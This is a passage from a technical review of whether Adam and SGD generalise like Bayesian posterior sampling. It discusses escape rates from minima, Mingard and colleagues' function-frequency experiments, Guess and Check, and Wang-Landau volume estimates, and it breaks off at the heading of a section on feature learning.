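Xie and colleagues derive these dependences more carefully. In their derivation, H is the curvature along the escape direction, and further terms account for the curvature at the saddle point on top of the barrier. SGD leaves sharp minima much sooner than flat ones, and the difference is smaller for Adam. They suggest that this partly explains why Adam often generalises worse than SGD.

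Suppose a sharp minimum with curvature 4 and a flat minimum with curvature 1 have the same loss and the same barrier between them. Suppose also that the step sizes make log τ, the log of the escape time, equal to 5 at the sharp minimum under both SGD and Adam. At the flat minimum, log τ is then 20 under SGD and 10 under Adam. Ignoring smaller factors, SGD stays in the flat minimum about three million times as long as in the sharp one, and Adam about 150 times as long. If the minima differ only in this one direction, the flat one has only twice the posterior probability of the sharp one.

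So both optimizers favour the flat minimum far more than the posterior does, and SGD favours it more than Adam. If this theory is right, SGD generalises better than Adam because it has a stronger preference for flatness, not because it samples the posterior more faithfully. An optimizer with the opposite preconditioner to Adam's should favour flat minima even more than SGD does. *Combining Adam and its Inverse Counterpart to Enhance Generalization* (2026) applies the same escape theory to such a method. With P = √C, the simple formula gives a temperature proportional to H^{3/2}, and log τ at the flat minimum in the example becomes 40.

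Quadrupling the batch size divides SGD's temperature by four but only halves Adam's. This is consistent with the scaling rule that Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues derive for AdamW, which doubles the step size and weight decay when the batch size quadruples. The rule also adjusts β₁ and β₂, and their tests on a language model with 160 million weights suggested that this adjustment may work better in practice than the one in the 2022 paper.

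It is less clear how far to trust the escape rates. Xie and colleagues assume that the weights reach a local equilibrium before escaping and that the noise is weak. They defend both assumptions by citing earlier experiments in which escapes taking between 50 and 100,000 steps fitted the theory well. Their version of Adam also uses a full preconditioning matrix instead of a diagonal one, and Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues point out that Xie and colleagues' SDE for Adam has no formal guarantee of accuracy.

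The escape time also depends on the form of the gradient noise. *Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (2020) models this noise as heavy-tailed, meaning that very large jumps are not especially rare. The escape time then grows as a power of 1/ε, where ε is a constant that depends on the learning rate, and the leading formula contains a measure of a set of points but no barrier height. The paper also concludes, by a different argument, that SGD leaves sharp minima sooner than Adam. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues doubt this paper's mathematics as well, saying that the method is sound only under very specific conditions.

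Training usually passes saddle points, where the loss curves downwards in some directions, before it reaches a minimum. Xie and colleagues' analysis finds that Adam has an advantage over SGD at these points. The mean squared distance that SGD's noise carries the weights in a given number of steps is proportional to the size of the curvature, so SGD moves away slowly when the loss curves down only gently. Adam's distance hardly depends on curvature. *Dimension-Free Saddle-Point Escape in Muon* (2026) is less favourable to Adam. It gives a lower bound on the time AdamW needs to leave a saddle, which grows at least as the square root of the number of weights. This result assumes that the escape direction is spread thinly over many weights, each with substantial noise of its own. Adam then normalises by the noise, which drowns out the weak signal in each weight.

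### Whether training ever reaches equilibrium

Much of this theory describes a process that has run long enough for its starting point not to matter. Real training probably stops far short of that. Mandt and colleagues note that the time to leave a minimum is typically exponential in the height of the barrier, and they use this to justify studying one minimum at a time. They divide a run into a search for a minimum, a fairly direct descent into it and a final stage of sampling around it. They say it is hard to make any general statement about the search, but if barriers are too high to cross later, the search determines which region the optimizer ends up in.

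Even within one valley, flat directions take a long time to settle. The variance approaches its stationary value over about 1/(ηPH) steps. For SGD with a step size of 0.1, that is 10 steps at curvature 1 and 10 million steps at curvature one in a million. For Adam with a step size of 0.001 and batches of 1,000, assuming C = H/B, it is about 30 and 30,000 steps at the same two curvatures. Adam's rescaling therefore brings flat directions much closer to their stationary spread in a run of ordinary length. Neither optimizer can settle along directions with no curvature, and neural networks have many of these.

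Hennick and De Baerdemacker criticise the quadratic model because it cannot describe minima that are flat in some directions. They also observe that SGD's weights spread faster than Brownian motion early in training, before the slow spreading that their porous-medium model describes. Developers also usually lower the step size towards zero, so the temperature falls throughout the run and the weights stop moving near wherever they are.

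Another approach is to study which solutions a training run reaches first. Luo and colleagues do this for *grokking*, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to generalise only much later. They trained networks with Adam and an L2 penalty on small problems in arithmetic and group theory. In their account, the starting weights lie on a thin outer shell in weight space, solutions that memorise the data form a shell inside it, and solutions that generalise form a core. Training moves inward, so it reaches the memorising solutions first. They define both sets of solutions by what Adam can reach from the initialisation, and calculate how long it takes to get from one to the other.

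In that setting the distribution of outcomes depends heavily on when training stops. A run that stops soon after fitting the data ends at a memorising solution, and a longer run from the same start ends at a generalising one. The posterior probability of each kind of solution does not depend on training time.

The objection from equilibrium does not apply to every Bayesian account. Mingard and colleagues' account depends on which functions training finds first, and neither it nor the basin volume hypothesis assumes that a run moves between regions. The regression example involves no equilibrium either, yet gradient descent samples the posterior exactly and sign descent doesn't. The objection does weaken arguments based on escape rates, including the argument that SGD ends in flatter regions than Adam because it leaves sharp ones sooner. If few runs cross a barrier after the early search,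 where they end depends mainly on the starting weights and the path of descent, and Adam changes that path from the first step.

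## Whether Adam finds functions as often as Bayesian sampling does

Adam takes a different path through weight space from SGD, but that doesn't necessarily change how often training ends at each function. Mingard and colleagues (2020, revised 2021) tested this by training small networks many thousands of times and counting how often they ended up computing each function. On clean data, functions that were more probable under the Bayesian posterior also came up more often under Adam. The match was approximate and varied with the batch size and the optimizer.

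### How the experiment counted functions

Each experiment was a two-class problem with one fixed training set and one fixed test set. The image experiments usually used 10,000 training images and 100 test images, such as handwritten digits labeled odd or even. The standard network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units and nearly 1.9 million weights. The group stopped each run after the first pass through the data that ended with no training errors, and discarded runs that never reached that point. They estimated the optimizer distribution from between 10,000 and a million repetitions in each setting.

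They estimated the posterior with a Gaussian process instead of sampling random weights, which would practically never fit 10,000 images. If the layers of a random network are infinitely wide, its outputs on any set of images follow a joint Gaussian distribution whose covariances depend on the architecture. Conditioning on the training labels gives another Gaussian distribution for the outputs on the test images. Each draw from it is a list of 100 numbers, one per test image, and their signs define a function.

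This calculation is exact for the Gaussian process only when the loss is squared error. Most of the Adam experiments used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. For these, the group used a further approximation, expectation propagation, to estimate the posterior probability of each function that Adam found.

Valle Pérez and colleagues had earlier checked how well a Gaussian process describes networks of finite width. They sampled ten million random networks with two hidden layers of 784 units and recorded how each labelled ten images of digits. The frequencies of the labellings agreed very closely with those from the Gaussian process. This supports using the approximation for untrained networks on a few images, but it is weaker support for using it to estimate the posterior after 10,000 training examples, where small errors in the prior could add up.

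### The baseline with SGD

The cleanest comparison used SGD and squared error on the digits, with a million training runs and a million posterior samples. Average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the posterior samples. The two methods shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70 per cent of SGD's probability and 99.96 per cent of the posterior's. The two probabilities of a common function typically differed by less than a factor of ten. That is a small difference, because the average probability of a function that fits the training data is about 10⁻³⁰.

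A million runs are enough to estimate only the highest probabilities in that range. Mingard and colleagues excluded functions that appeared fewer than ten times, so their comparison stops at probabilities of about 10⁻⁵. They say they can only conjecture that SGD also follows the posterior at all lower probabilities.

The method can detect differences that don't show up in average error. The group also sampled from the neural tangent kernel, which approximates gradient descent for infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps. The kernel samples had an average error of 1.69 per cent, between those of SGD and the posterior. Yet functions that made up about a third of SGD's probability never appeared in ten million kernel samples. Similar test errors alone would therefore not show that Adam and Bayesian sampling find the same functions.

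### Adam on clothing, film reviews and radar signals

The group used Adam and cross-entropy loss to train three networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. The average error was 2.11 per cent for a fully connected network, 2.25 per cent for a convolutional network, and 1.96 per cent for a convolutional network with max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of the image. Adding max-pooling raised the probability of the most accurate function under both Adam and the posterior, as the architecture view predicts.

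The probabilities correlated strongly in all three networks, but were not as close to equal as in the SGD baseline. Mingard and colleagues think expectation propagation may be the cause. When they instead trained the max-pooling network on squared error, one function accounted for more than 99 per cent of both the trained networks and the posterior samples. But they used SGD for this test, in 2,000 runs. Because one function was so dominant, the result is also weak evidence about whether the two methods agree on the others.

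They again used Adam to train an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, with 45,000 reviews for training and 50 for testing. The average error over 10,000 runs was 4.28 per cent, and they describe the correlation with the posterior as reasonable.

The raw numbers behind these plots are less reassuring. On the film reviews, the estimated posterior probabilities of all the functions Adam found totalled less than 0.001%. If the estimates were right, Adam would be missing almost the whole posterior. The group concluded that expectation propagation underestimates probabilities, and multiplied every estimate by 115,000 to make the total one. For the digits, the factor was only 3.59.

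There are good reasons to think the approximation is at fault. In tests on a much smaller network, expectation propagation badly underestimated the probabilities of complex functions. On the film reviews, direct sampling with squared error gave posterior probabilities of the same order of magnitude as the training frequencies. But after the correction, the total is one whether or not Adam misses probable functions, and the plots omit functions that Adam never found. The cross-entropy results therefore show that, among the functions Adam finds, it finds the more probable ones more often, but not how much of the posterior those functions cover.

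An experiment on radar signals from the ionosphere avoids this problem because it used Adam with squared error and sampled the posterior directly. The network had three hidden layers of 256 units, with 301 training examples and 50 test examples. Adam's average error was 4.59 per cent and the posterior's was 5.41 per cent. Functions that both methods found held 99.8 per cent of Adam's probability but only 43.1 per cent of the posterior's, so more than half of the posterior's probability was on functions that Adam never found.

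Adam may have been more selective than the posterior here, which would fit its lower error. The gap could also come from the sampling. If there were far fewer training runs than posterior samples, many functions would appear only in the larger sample even if the two distributions were identical. Mingard and colleagues also caution that Adam did not find these functions at this level of sampling.

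### Batch size, learning rate and the choice of optimizer

Adam's results depend on the batch size. On the digits with cross-entropy, its average error was 1.13 per cent with batches of 32, 2.20 per cent with batches of 128 and 2.67 per cent with batches of 512. Since the posterior does not depend on the batch size, Adam can match it exactly for at most one of these sizes. With batches of 512, quadrupling the learning rate reduced the error to 2.14 per cent and made the probabilities of the most common functions very similar to those with batches of 128.

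The effect of batch size also depends on the loss. With squared-error loss, the average error fell from 1.88 to 1.22 per cent as the batch size rose from 32 to 128. It is unclear whether this result is for Adam. The figure's caption names Adam, but the main text describes SGD, and the error at batch size 32 matches the SGD baseline.

In the published version of the paper, Mingard and colleagues added a test that varied the learning rate from a hundredth of the default to eight times the default, with 200 test images. For both Adam and SGD, the probability of finding a function stayed roughly proportional to its posterior probability in each example they show. The probabilities from two sets of Adam runs whose learning rates differed by a factor of 400 still correlated fairly strongly.

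They also compared Adam with three other optimizers that rescale each coordinate of the gradient, using batches of 128. The table gives the average error when training stopped at the first pass without training errors, and after 64 more passes.

| Optimizer | Error at first zero-error pass | Error after 64 more passes |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 2.20% | 1.73% |
| Adagrad | 2.63% | 2.19% |
| Adadelta | 1.23% | 1.17% |
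| RMSprop | 1.02% | 1.01% |

The probabilities with which Adam, Adagrad, RMSprop and Adadelta found functions all correlated well with the posterior. Adam's probabilities were very similar to Adagrad's, and RMSprop's to Adadelta's, but the two pairs differed noticeably from each other. All four optimizers rescale the gradient, and Adam and RMSprop both divide by a running root-mean-square of it, so rescaling alone can't explain the difference. With batches of 32 instead of 128, Adam came very close to RMSprop. The researchers mostly used default settings and say that a fair ranking would need more tuning, so the pairs may reflect step sizes more than any deeper difference between the optimizers.

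This comparison shows that changing the batch size can alter Adam's distribution about as much as replacing Adam with RMSprop. It did not include plain SGD, so it does not isolate the effect of adding a preconditioner to SGD.

Training for longer reduced the scatter around the posterior, although the margin theorems might suggest the reverse. Those theorems describe a limit far beyond 64 passes, which are only about 5,000 steps at this batch size.

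### Where the agreement weakens

The agreement depends on how strongly the data favour a few functions. With 1,000 training digits instead of 10,000, Adam had a higher average error, 6.65 per cent, and matched the posterior less closely. For Adagrad with squared error, also with 1,000 digits, the functions found by posterior sampling accounted for only about 40 per cent of the optimizer's probability.

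Random labels had a larger effect. With 20 per cent of the training labels randomised, the network had to fit roughly 1,000 wrong labels, since about half the random ones were correct by chance. With clean labels and the same 50 test images, SGD had an average error of 2.64 per cent and the posterior 3.22 per cent. SGD also found essentially every function in the posterior sample.

The table shows the share of each distribution that falls on functions found by both methods, for the comparisons that sampled the posterior directly.

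| Data | Optimizer | Share of the posterior | Share of the optimizer's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | SGD | 99.96% | 97.70% |
| Film reviews | Adadelta | 54.1% | 77.0% |
| Radar signals | Adam | 43.1% | 99.8% |
| Digits, 20% random labels | SGD | 99.3% | 24.3% |

Despite the inconsistent caption, the last row is almost certainly a result for SGD, because SGD is named both in the figure's labels and in a fuller figure in the appendix. Adam might do better or worse than SGD.

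On the radar signals, Adam found only part of what the posterior contained, while on the random labels, SGD spread far beyond it. SGD's average error there was 13.4 per cent, or about seven of the 50 images, compared with 5.8 per cent, or about three images, for the posterior. There are some 20,000 ways to get three images wrong and 100 million ways to get seven wrong, so SGD's runs were scattered over a much larger set of functions. Limited sampling can explain why two broad distributions overlap little, but not why SGD made more than twice as many errors.

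### The tests on Boolean functions

In earlier work from the group, Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the network with seven yes-or-no inputs on 118 of the 128 input combinations. They compared how often each function appeared with its probability under a Gaussian-process posterior. Plain SGD failed to reach zero training error on this task, so they replaced it with a variant that more often picks examples the network has recently got wrong. They also trained with Adam, which worked only with squared error. For both optimizers, the function frequencies agreed closely with the posterior, though there was some scatter.

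This is weaker evidence for Adam than it appears. The group averaged each function's probability over many training sets, counting it as zero for any training set the function did not fit. Each training set leaves out ten inputs, so a function that is wrong on one input fits only the 8 per cent of training sets that leave out that input, and a function that is wrong on two fits only 0.6 per cent. Functions closer to the target therefore get higher averages under both methods. Even an algorithm that chose uniformly among the 1,024 functions that fit each training set would show some correlation with the posterior.

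The agreement also depended on the prior. It was close when the Gaussian process's weights had a spread parameter of 10, but much worse at 1. One possible reason is that the calculation replaced the hard threshold on the network's output with a soft one, which is a poor substitute when outputs are small. But because the spread could be chosen freely, a good match at one value is less convincing than a match at the value used to initialize the network.

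A later Boolean experiment by Mingard and colleagues removes most of these doubts, though it reports results for SGD, not Adam. They trained on 32 of the 128 combinations, few enough for random weights to fit by chance. They could therefore estimate the posterior by drawing ten billion random settings of the weights and keeping those that fit, without a Gaussian process or any assumption about width. For every target function they tried, the probabilities under SGD were of the same order of magnitude as those under the posterior. With cross-entropy, SGD gave the most likely functions roughly twice their posterior probability. They point out that a factor of two is tiny compared with the full range of probabilities, but can noticeably change the average error when it applies to the dominant function.

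### How many separate tests the agreement represents

Agreement on 913 functions amounts to far fewer than 913 separate confirmations. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different digit images are almost independent, both under SGD and under the posterior. Suppose a network always gets 97 test images right and independently gets each of the other three wrong, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The chance that it gets only the first of the three wrong is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, and similar products give the probabilities of all eight possible functions. Two methods that agree on those three probabilities will therefore agree on all eight functions.

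Most of the agreement may therefore come from a few hard images that both methods tend to get wrong. The paper says the match on these images helps explain the strong correlations. Any good classifier might misclassify an ambiguous digit, whatever its bias. The test is not trivial, since the neural tangent kernel fails to find many of the same functions, but it is much less demanding than the number of functions suggests.

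Independence also means that small differences multiply as the test set grows. Suppose a typical outcome of Adam on 100 images is three times as probable under Adam as under the posterior. If each further set of 100 images behaves the same way, the factor is 9 on 200 images and about 59,000 on 1,000. The logarithms of the probabilities grow in the same proportion, so the agreement still looks good on a logarithmic scale. But this agreement doesn't show that Adam reproduces the posterior over complete functions to within a factor of ten. Larger tests are hard to run because doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of training runs needed.

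The networks were wide and shallow, partly so that the Gaussian process would describe them well. Very wide networks train almost like linear models. Mingard and colleagues note that gradient descent then provably samples from a Bayesian posterior, as it did in the regression example with two weights. Agreement with Bayesian sampling is therefore least surprising for SGD in wide networks. It is more informative for Adam, because sign descent, which follows Adam's path in the regression example, did not sample from the posterior there.

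None of the networks was a transformer, and Adam ran without the weight decay that developers use for language models. Language models also don't reach zero error on their training text, so a posterior restricted to functions that make no training errors doesn't describe them directly. The results are good evidence that Adam's rescaling does not overturn a strong bias in a small classifier, but they provide little evidence about which solutions Adam finds when the bias is weak or when the network must learn new features.

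### Posteriors from Monte Carlo sampling

Monte Carlo methods avoid the infinite-width approximation by sampling the weights of a finite network step by step. Mingard and colleagues mention that Wenzel and colleagues used such methods in 2020 and found larger performance differences between Bayesian and SGD-trained networks than the Gaussian-process studies had. The infinite-width approximation might therefore obscure real differences. The Monte Carlo samples could also be inaccurate, since Scherlis and Belrose point out that Langevin dynamics may need unrealistically long runs before its samples represent the posterior.

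*Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) compares Adam with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients to propose long moves through weight space. One of the networks it tests has a single hidden layer and learns from data generated by another network, the teacher. In this setting, a single posterior sample should have twice the squared error of the average prediction over many samples, because the teacher is itself distributed like a posterior sample given the data. The average squared difference between two independent samples is twice the variance, while the average squared difference between a sample and the mean equals the variance.

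With ReLU units, Adam's error was comparable to that of a single Monte Carlo sample, as it would be if Adam drew from the posterior. With tanh units, Adam's error levelled off at about half the single-sample value, so one network trained with Adam predicted almost as well as an average over many samples from the metastable state, where the sampler lingers for a long time. A random draw from those samples would not normally be that accurate, so Adam departed from Bayesian sampling in this case. The comparison measures error, not how often Adam finds each function, so the ReLU result is consistent with posterior sampling but does not establish it. The results do suggest that the activation function affects the answer, and the fully connected and convolutional networks in Mingard and colleagues' experiments all used ReLU.

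## Whether random weights that fit the data generalise as well as trained ones

If random weights that fit the training data generalised as well as trained ones, we could explain generalisation without appealing to Adam or any other optimizer. *Guess and Check* tests this most directly. It draws weights from the initialisation distribution until some fit every training example, which samples the Bayesian posterior exactly, as Mingard and colleagues did for Boolean functions.

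The obstacle is the number of random draws needed to find weights that fit the data. A classifier that answered at random would fit 16 yes-or-no labels about once in 65,000 draws and 32 labels about once in four billion. The odds for a random network are different, but the number of draws needed still grows exponentially with the number of examples.

### The dispute over Guess and Check

Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis in 2022, after comparing Guess and Check with SGD on small image tasks. Among networks with similar loss, the two methods gave similar test accuracy. They concluded that generalisation comes mainly from the architecture and that SGD's bias is secondary.

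Peleg and Hein (2024) traced this result partly to the initial weights in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. They used 16 examples to teach a small convolutional network to tell handwritten 0s from 7s, and collected 2,000 networks with SGD and 2,000 with Guess and Check. When they drew every initial weight uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, average accuracy on new digits was 83.6 per cent for SGD and 82.8 per cent for Guess and Check. With better-scaled initial weights, SGD's average rose to 96.3 per cent, while Guess and Check's hardly changed.

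The scale of the weights affects SGD but not Guess and Check. Multiplying a layer of this ReLU network by five multiplies the outputs by five, which doesn't change the predicted class. But under SGD, a correctly classified example contributes to the gradient in proportion to $1/(1+e^{z})$, where z is the gap between the outputs for the right and wrong classes. This factor is 0.27 at z = 1 and about two billionths at z = 20. Large initial weights make z large as soon as the network fits the data, so SGD almost stops there and leaves examples close to the boundary between the classes. Adam divides by the gradient's size, so it should be less prone to this stalling, though its usual steps are small compared with weights near 1. Peleg and Hein tested only SGD.

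Peleg and Hein also object to how Chiang and colleagues compared networks of different widths. Scaling up the weights of a ReLU network that fits the data lowers its loss, so a fair comparison has to correct for scale. Chiang and colleagues divided the output by the product of the sizes of the weight matrices, and found that at a fixed value of the corrected loss, wider networks from Guess and Check generalised better. When Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest slope of the output with respect to the input, the trend reversed. Average test accuracy needs no such correction. On that measure, greater width improved SGD but made little difference to Guess and Check, while greater depth made Guess and Check worse and didn't help SGD.

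Part of SGD's advantage over Guess and Check comes from training after the network has fitted the data. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found, which already made no training errors, test accuracy improved in almost every case. But SGD kept an advantage even when stopped early. After one pass through the data, its corrected losses were comparable to those of Guess and Check, and its accuracy at a given loss was still higher.

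This is strong evidence that random sampling does worse than SGD on these tasks, but Peleg and Hein's comparisons with Guess and Check used at most 32 training examples, and a great many functions can fit so few examples.

### Volume estimates from molecular dynamics

Physicists can measure the volume of a rare region without waiting for a random draw to hit it. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat the weights as the coordinates of particles and the loss as their energy. They use molecular dynamics to estimate how much of weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance, and define entropy as the logarithm of that volume. Zhang had earlier used a similar approach on a toy spiral classification task in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), and found that the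 largest-volume solutions had very high test accuracy.

Yang and colleagues extended this to arithmetic, tabular data, images and language modelling. At low training loss, networks in most of the volume usually roughly matched or beat well-tuned SGD on test performance. According to the abstract of the published version, *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), the advantage is larger in narrower networks. The width test was the one that used Adam as the baseline, and the advantage faded at a width of 1,000. A related study, *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, found a larger advantage on tasks that show grokking, where gradient-based optimizers can get trapped in solutions that fit the data but don't generalise.

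The Guess and Check results favour the optimizer, while the molecular dynamics results favour random sampling. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that training set size explained the disagreement, and tested this with 30, 300 and 600 examples.

### The Wang-Landau algorithm

The new experiment used networks with between 75,958 and 151,862 weights, each either +1 or −1, so measuring volume means counting weight settings. There are far too many settings to list. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Density of states in neural networks* that checking every setting of just 100 such weights, at one per nanosecond, would take more than 10¹³ years.

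The Wang-Landau algorithm estimates g(A, Q), the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q, by walking through weight space. An ordinary random walk would spend nearly all its time at the commonest accuracies. If we knew g, we could visit each setting with probability proportional to 1/g, and every pair of accuracies would get equal time. The algorithm learns g as it walks, starting with g = 1 everywhere and an update factor f = e:

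1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights (usually three to nine in this experiment) and compute the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)).
3. Multiply g at the current pair of accuracies by f, whether or not the walk moved, and add one to that pair's visit count.
4. When the least-visited pair has at least about 80 per cent of the average number of visits, replace f by √f, reset the counts and continue.

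Step 3 makes the walk less likely to return to pairs it has already visited often, which pushes it towards rare ones. Suppose one pair has a million times as many settings as another. The walk visits both equally often only when the estimates of g also differ by a factor of a million. It then accepts one in a million proposals to go from the rare pair to the common one, which balances how rarely proposals from the common pair lead to the rare one. Each square root halves log f, and Pakman and colleagues stopped when log f had fallen from 1 to 2⁻¹⁷.

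To speed this up, they ran four or six walks in parallel, each confined to its own overlapping range of accuracies, and let them swap networks. The longest run still took 645 hours. They counted only networks with at most five training errors, over a range of test accuracy about 10 percentage points wide that included the peak. Mele and colleagues had already applied the algorithm to binary networks but measured only training error, so their results don't show how well those networks generalise.

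### Random sampling against Adam

The number of networks with no training errors peaks at one test accuracy and falls so steeply on both sides that a random draw from them would almost certainly land near the peak. Pakman and colleagues therefore take the accuracy at the peak as the result of random sampling. They compare it with the accuracy that gradient training reaches on ten-class problems with images of digits and clothing.

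They trained both of their baselines with Adam, using a method called BinaryConnect. BinaryConnect keeps a real-valued copy of every weight, runs the network with the signs of those copies, and applies the gradient updates to the copies. The baseline they label "GD" is Adam on the full training set, and the one they label "SGD" is Adam on small batches. The study therefore does not include plain SGD, although it is usually read as a test of SGD's bias. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

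| Images | Network | Training examples | Random sampling | Adam, full batch | Adam, small batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Base | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| | | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| | | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| | Deeper | 30 | 29.5 | 55.2 | 46.2 |
| | | 300 | 70.5 | 78.8 | 77.0 |
| | | 600 | 72.9 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| | Wider | 30 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 58.0 |
| | | 300 | 68.7 | 84.1 | 83.6 |
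| | | 600 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 87.3 |
| Clothing | Base | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| | | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| | | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |
| | Deeper | 30 | 32.4 | 53.6 | 49.9 |
| | | 300 | 61.5 | 72.8 | 67.6 |
| | | 600 | 65.6 | 71.0 | 72.4 |
| | Wider | 30 | 33.4 | 61.2 | 59.0 |
| | | 300 | 62.0 | 77.5 | 76.9 |
| | | 600 | 68.1 | 79.6 | 79.8 |

Adam did better than random sampling in every comparison, by 17 to 30 percentage points with 30 examples and by 5 to 14 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias is essential when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. The peak in the count also became sharper with more data in every case, so networks that fit the data became more alike in accuracy.

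The trend is not entirely clear. Most of the fall in Adam's lead over random sampling happened between 30 and 300 examples. Between 300 and 600, small-batch Adam's lead grew in three of the six cases, though by no more than about one point, which is less than the spread between training runs. Some of the fall also occurred because both methods were approaching 100 per cent accuracy, which left less room for a gap. For the base network on digits, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch Adam with 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

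Batch size mattered too. With 600 digits, the base network trained on small batches scored 6.8 points below the one trained on the full batch, and only 6.7 points above random sampling. Adam's measured advantage over random sampling therefore depends heavily on the training settings.

Training-set size also can't fully explain the earlier disagreement. Pakman and colleagues place the molecular-dynamics experiments among those with plenty of data, but Yang and colleagues trained on only 250 images of digits, fewer than the 300 in the middle rows of the table. The two studies differ in their networks, whether the weights are continuous, and the baseline optimizer, and any of these could contribute. More data probably does narrow the gap, which would fit Mingard and colleagues' finding that posterior samples made slightly fewer errors than SGD with 10,000 training digits. There is no similar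 direct comparison for ordinary-width networks with continuous weights trained with Adam on that much data.

### Why random sampling should improve with data

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves that uniformly random weights can generalise in deep ReLU networks. The proof assumes that a smaller network, of width w and depth d, closely approximates the true function. A larger network, of width W and depth D, can then reproduce the smaller one with many different settings of its weights. In each layer, w units carry out the smaller network's computation, and the weights into them from the other units stay near zero. This restricts about wWD of the larger network's roughly W²D weights, and the rest can take any value.

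If each restricted weight must fall within a fraction 1/q of its range, these good networks fill at least about $q^{-wWD}$ of weight space. A network that is wrong on a fraction t of inputs fits n random examples with probability at most $e^{-tn}$. So networks with an error rate above t that still fit the data fill, on average, no more than $e^{-tn}$ of the space. The good networks outweigh them when

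$$t>\frac{wWD\,\ln q}{n}$$

The theorem has this form, up to constants and a small extra term. For W = 1,000, D = 10 and w = 5, about 50,000 of some ten million weights are restricted, so the number of examples needed depends on the 50,000. But in general ln q can grow in proportion to the depth of the small network, and even for a depth of two the guarantee would probably need more than a million examples. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error is roughly Wε, which is useless at this width unless fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong.

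The 1/n in the bound agrees with the improvement Pakman and colleagues measured in random sampling. It doesn't imply that the gap to Adam will close, since Adam also improves with more data.

### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem simple enough for exact comparison, which is to recover an unknown low-rank matrix from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. In the experiments, the matrix is 5 by 5 and has rank one. Nine numbers determine such a matrix, so 15 measurements can be enough to identify it, but infinitely many matrices of higher rank fit the same measurements. The "network" is a product of weight matrices, with or without an activation function between them.

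Their first theorem shows that, for odd activation functions such as tanh or for no activation, Guess and Check becomes no better than drawing weights without looking at the data as the width grows. This happens because each entry of the product is a sum of more and more random terms, so the entries approach independent Gaussian numbers, and measuring some combinations of independent numbers reveals nothing about the others. With two layers and no activation, gradient descent from small initial weights is known to recover the matrix at any width under suitable conditions. It is therefore proven that, in this case, random sampling fails and the useful bias comes from the optimizer.

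Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the rest. If every layer doubled the ratio between the strongest direction and the next, ten layers would make it about 1,000, and the product would be almost rank one. Alexander and colleagues prove that the chance of Guess and Check failing shrinks in proportion to one over the depth. The theorem assumes no activation function, a particular scaling of the weights and a target of rank one. The last assumption matters because a strong preference for rank one would not help to recover a matrix of full rank.

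The width theorem is consistent with Madhow and Wang's result, because their bound grows with W and so also becomes useless if the network widens while the number of examples stays fixed. Gradient descent's success on a problem doesn't imply that Adam would succeed there too. Li and colleagues found that Adam was worse than SGD at recovering a low-rank matrix from a product of several matrices, so on this kind of problem Adam may lack some of the bias that makes gradient descent succeed.

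### The same answers from different weights

Even if Adam and random sampling were equally accurate, they could find different functions, as SGD and the neural tangent kernel did despite similar accuracy. For example, two networks with 80 per cent accuracy on the same 10,000 images make 2,000 errors each, so they could disagree on up to 4,000 images.

Networks can also give the same output for every input and still differ in ways that matter later. In *The Grokked Illusion*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared two small transformers that add numbers modulo 67. They trained one with AdamW and used molecular dynamics to draw the other from the largest-volume solutions, keeping the overall size of the weights equal. Both answered every test question correctly, and the training and test sets together cover all 4,489 possible questions, so the two networks computed the same function.

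The researchers then used AdamW to train both networks on the original examples plus 500 new ones with random labels. Accuracy on the original test questions fell to about 75 per cent for the network first trained with AdamW, and to about 95 per cent for the sampled one. When the new examples instead followed an addition rule with a different modulus, accuracy was about 97 per cent for the first network and about 100 per cent for the second.

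They link the difference to *effective rank*, which measures how evenly a weight matrix uses its directions and can reach 128 in these layers. In one attention matrix it was 2.2 after training with AdamW and 96.8 in the sampled network. They interpret the higher value as a richer representation that protects old knowledge. A simpler reading is that sampling leaves weights random wherever the task doesn't constrain them, because 96.8 is close to the effective rank of a 128-by-128 matrix of independent Gaussian numbers, which is about 103.

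The main comparison used one starting network of each kind and repeated only the later training, so it is unclear how typical either network is. The AdamW run also had strong weight decay and a somewhat lower training loss. Without a network trained by SGD, the experiment can't separate the effect of Adam's rescaling from those of weight decay or gradient training in general.

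## Whether Adam and SGD learn different functions at the same training loss

To isolate the effect of Adam's rescaling, we need to compare networks that differ only in the optimizer. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this, first on a task with only two informative inputs and then on images, text and logical rules. Networks trained with SGD tended to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label, while those trained with Adam made more use of other features too.

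### A straight boundary and a bent one

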